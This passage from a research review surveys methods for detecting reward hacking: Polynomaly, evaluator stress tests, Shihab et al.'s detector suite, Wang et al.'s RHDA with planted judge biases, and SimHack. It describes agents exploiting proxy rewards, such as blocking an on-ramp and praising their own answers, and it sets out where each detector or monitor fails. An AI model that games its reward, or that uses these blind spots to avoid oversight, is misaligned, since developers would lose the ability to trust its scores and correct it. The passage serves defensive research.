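Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour, and more capable agents often had a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, for example, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones learned to block the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator. Testing only the small networks would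 not have revealed this problem.

Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must classify the unknown one as misaligned or not. Their baseline detectors measured the distance between the two policies' actions. AUROCs ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

These scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and a single author labelled them. If a task had five misaligned policies and five acceptable ones, the AUROC would depend on only 25 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair would change it by four percentage points.

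A more basic problem is that distance from a trusted policy measures how much behavior has changed, not whether the change is harmful. A policy that has found a better way to do the task will also differ from the trusted one, while a harmful policy may differ only slightly at each step, like the insulin policy in the diabetes simulator. Comparing occupancy measures would reveal the resulting change in the patient's condition, but not whether an unfamiliar condition was better or worse.

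### Evaluator stress tests

A developer with only one evaluator can still produce a set of scores to compare. In an evaluator stress test, a method Akter, Shihab and Sharma published in 2026, the developer changes an exploitable feature of an output, keeps the content the same, and scores the output again. If the score changes a lot, the evaluator was rewarding the feature rather than the content.

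In this invented example, a judge scores two answers before and after an edit that removes headings and self-praise:

| Answer | Original score | Score after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Y | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |

X scored higher at first, but three of its points came from presentation. The developer is comparing E(x) with E(T(x)), where E is the evaluator and T is the edit. Each additional edit acts as another evaluator, so a single evaluator becomes a small ensemble whose members differ in a known way.

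This method can reveal an error that a whole panel of judges shares. If every judge overrates lists, they may all give the same answer a high score, but each score should fall when the developer rewrites the list as a paragraph. Scores alone can't reveal the shared error, so the method relies on the developer's outside knowledge that the edit shouldn't affect quality. If the edit does affect quality, the alarm is false. For example, a recipe is harder to follow when its numbered steps are rewritten as a paragraph.

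The test also covers only the features someone chooses to edit, and it won't reveal that an answer has left out something important. Each edit requires another call to the evaluator, so testing five features takes six times as many calls as scoring the output once. The developer must then check that the edits preserved the meaning.

The 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall that the 2026 version reports for stress tests in simulated environments are not evidence that perturbation works, because they describe an older suite of detectors. The July 2025 version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for a suite of six detectors, none of which perturbs anything.

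One detector in the older suite looks for unusual sequences of actions, another for scores far outside the normal range, and a third for signs of tampering with the code that calculates the reward. Two others compare the proxy with the true objective. This is possible in a simulator, but a developer who could measure the true objective during training would have little need for a detector.

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes for the test, and Shihab and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds by cross-validation on those episodes. They had another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, which they counted as hacks if at least three of the six detectors agreed. They left these labels out of the accuracy figures because testing the detectors against their own output would be circular. Monitoring added about 4.2% to the computation, down from 8.3% before they let episodes where the system already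 had high confidence skip the more computationally intensive checks.

Precision would also change in use. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were hacks, the reported precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall from 78% to about 43% if only 5% of episodes were hacks in practice.

### Finding when hacking started

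A developer who discovers hacking at the end of a training run also needs to know when it began, to go back to an earlier version of the model. Methods for finding the starting point are hard to test because ordinary runs have no record of it. A measure such as the exploitation rate doesn't provide it either, since the rate can be well above zero from the first check.

Wang and colleagues solved this by planting a known bias in the training judge. A clean judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, a phrase of good wishes, or praise for the answer itself. The 4-billion-parameter model being trained received only the total score, but the researchers could see both parts.

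They trained the model with each of the four biases on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs and clearly damaged the model in some of them. After training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus.

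Hacking was considered to have started when the average bonus passed a threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and, at the same time, the planted feature appeared in at least a set share of the highest-scoring answers (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). Each of the 12 combinations of thresholds gave a start date. The most common date became the reference onset, and the earliest and latest dates gave a range.

The dates were closer together when the start was more definite. In the HealthBench run with planted words, all 12 dates fell between steps 91 and 95. In the VerInstruct run with a planted format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the model had difficulty producing the format and adopted it gradually.

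The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to the clean scores, the bonuses or the reference dates. Wang and colleagues' own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading and analysing the training log. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about which feature the trained model is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down the period in which it became common.

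They compared RHDA with general coding agents and with a simpler monitor that examined three answers, along with the model's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor judged each step separately. All three detectors in this table used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus:

| Prompts and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
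| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, good wishes | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alarm |

RHDA's errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 for the coding agent. Most of RHDA's total came from the format run, where its answer was 82 steps after the reference onset but still within the range. Measured from the nearest end of each range, its errors totaled 11 steps, compared with 80 for the coding agent. Guessing the same step for every run would have given a total error of at least 964 steps, so both detectors extracted a lot of information from the logs.

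The simple monitor missed three of the six runs, and showing it the total scores didn't help. An answer that ends by wishing the reader well looks suspicious only when nearly every late answer ends that way and few early ones did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses a similar idea for coding agents, giving the detector a group of runs and asking which ones are hacks.

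RHDA was also fairly consistent. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four of the runs, its answers typically varied by about 8 steps, while the simple monitor's varied by more than 160. RHDA cost about 5 cents per run, compared with about a third of a cent for the simple monitor. A coding agent based on Claude Opus cost $1.56 per run and was less accurate overall.

A detector can correctly identify when reward hacking began but misdescribe the problem. With a different language model, RHDA dated the start of the hacking in the HealthBench self-praise run to within one step but described it as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description might have removed the wrong incentive.

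Wang and colleagues scored the detectors only on the six hacked runs, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would have had perfect recall. Scoring the detectors on the two runs in which no hacking appeared could have provided at least a rough check on false alarms.

The test also does not measure how quickly a detector would catch reward hacking during training. RHDA had the complete log, so it could identify a hack from its most obvious examples and then trace it back to earlier ones. A live monitor would have to detect the hack while it was still rare. When the researchers limited how many times RHDA could use its tools, it often dated the hacking to near the end of the run, by which time the hack was obvious.

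The model tended to exploit a planted feature sooner if the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training, which left less time to react. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. On HealthBench, good wishes were about equally common in good and bad answers, and hacking began at step 68.

Another approach is to predict, before training begins, when reward hacking will start. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how hacking spreads. For eight new training set-ups, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

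Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs are hacks, so their onset would usually come later than Wang and colleagues' in the same run. The simulator learns from labelled outputs, so it also needs a detector that already recognises the hack. It can help a developer choose a training set-up in which a known hack will spread more slowly, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

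### What each method would catch

The cleaning robot example shows how disagreement, perturbation and comparison with a trusted policy differ. Suppose the robot has covered all four patches of dirt and the floor sensor gives it the maximum score of 24.

A second evaluator that weighs the contents of the bin would disagree with the floor sensor, because the bin is empty. A second floor sensor would give the same wrong reading of 24. A perturbation test could lift the rugs without moving the dirt, and the reading would drop to 20. The same test would not detect a robot that picked up a patch and never delivered it, because there would be no rug to lift.

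Comparing the robot with Osei's honest policy would immediately reveal that the robot covers dirt with a rug, because the honest policy never uses one. The comparison might not reveal a robot that picks up dirt normally and then fails to deliver the last patch. It could also raise a false alarm about a robot that had found a shorter route to the bin.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Likely false alarms |
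|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among evaluators | Errors that only some evaluators make | Errors they all share | Good outputs that some evaluators underrate |
| Perturbation | Dependence on a tested feature, even if all evaluators share it | Untested features and missing content | Edits that really do change quality |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | Behaviour unlike the trusted policy's, whatever its score | Harmful behaviour that looks familiar | Real improvements |

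RHDA most resembles a comparison with a trusted policy, using the early stages of the same training run as the reference. It would therefore have trouble detecting reward hacking in a model that was already exploiting the judge when training began.

The scores from these studies can't show which of the three methods is best, because no study tests all three on the same cases and the scores measure different things. Pan and colleagues report how well detectors rank policies, Shihab and colleagues report how accurately detectors label episodes, and Wang and colleagues report how closely detectors date an event.

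Wang and colleagues' environment could be used to compare detectors directly, because it has both hacked and unhacked runs and a clean score for every answer. Researchers would need to add a panel of judges, a set of edits and a measure of distance from the starting model, and decide how many judges receive the planted bias. If only the training judge had it, disagreement among the judges would probably look very effective as a detector, but if the whole panel had it, their scores might agree throughout the run.
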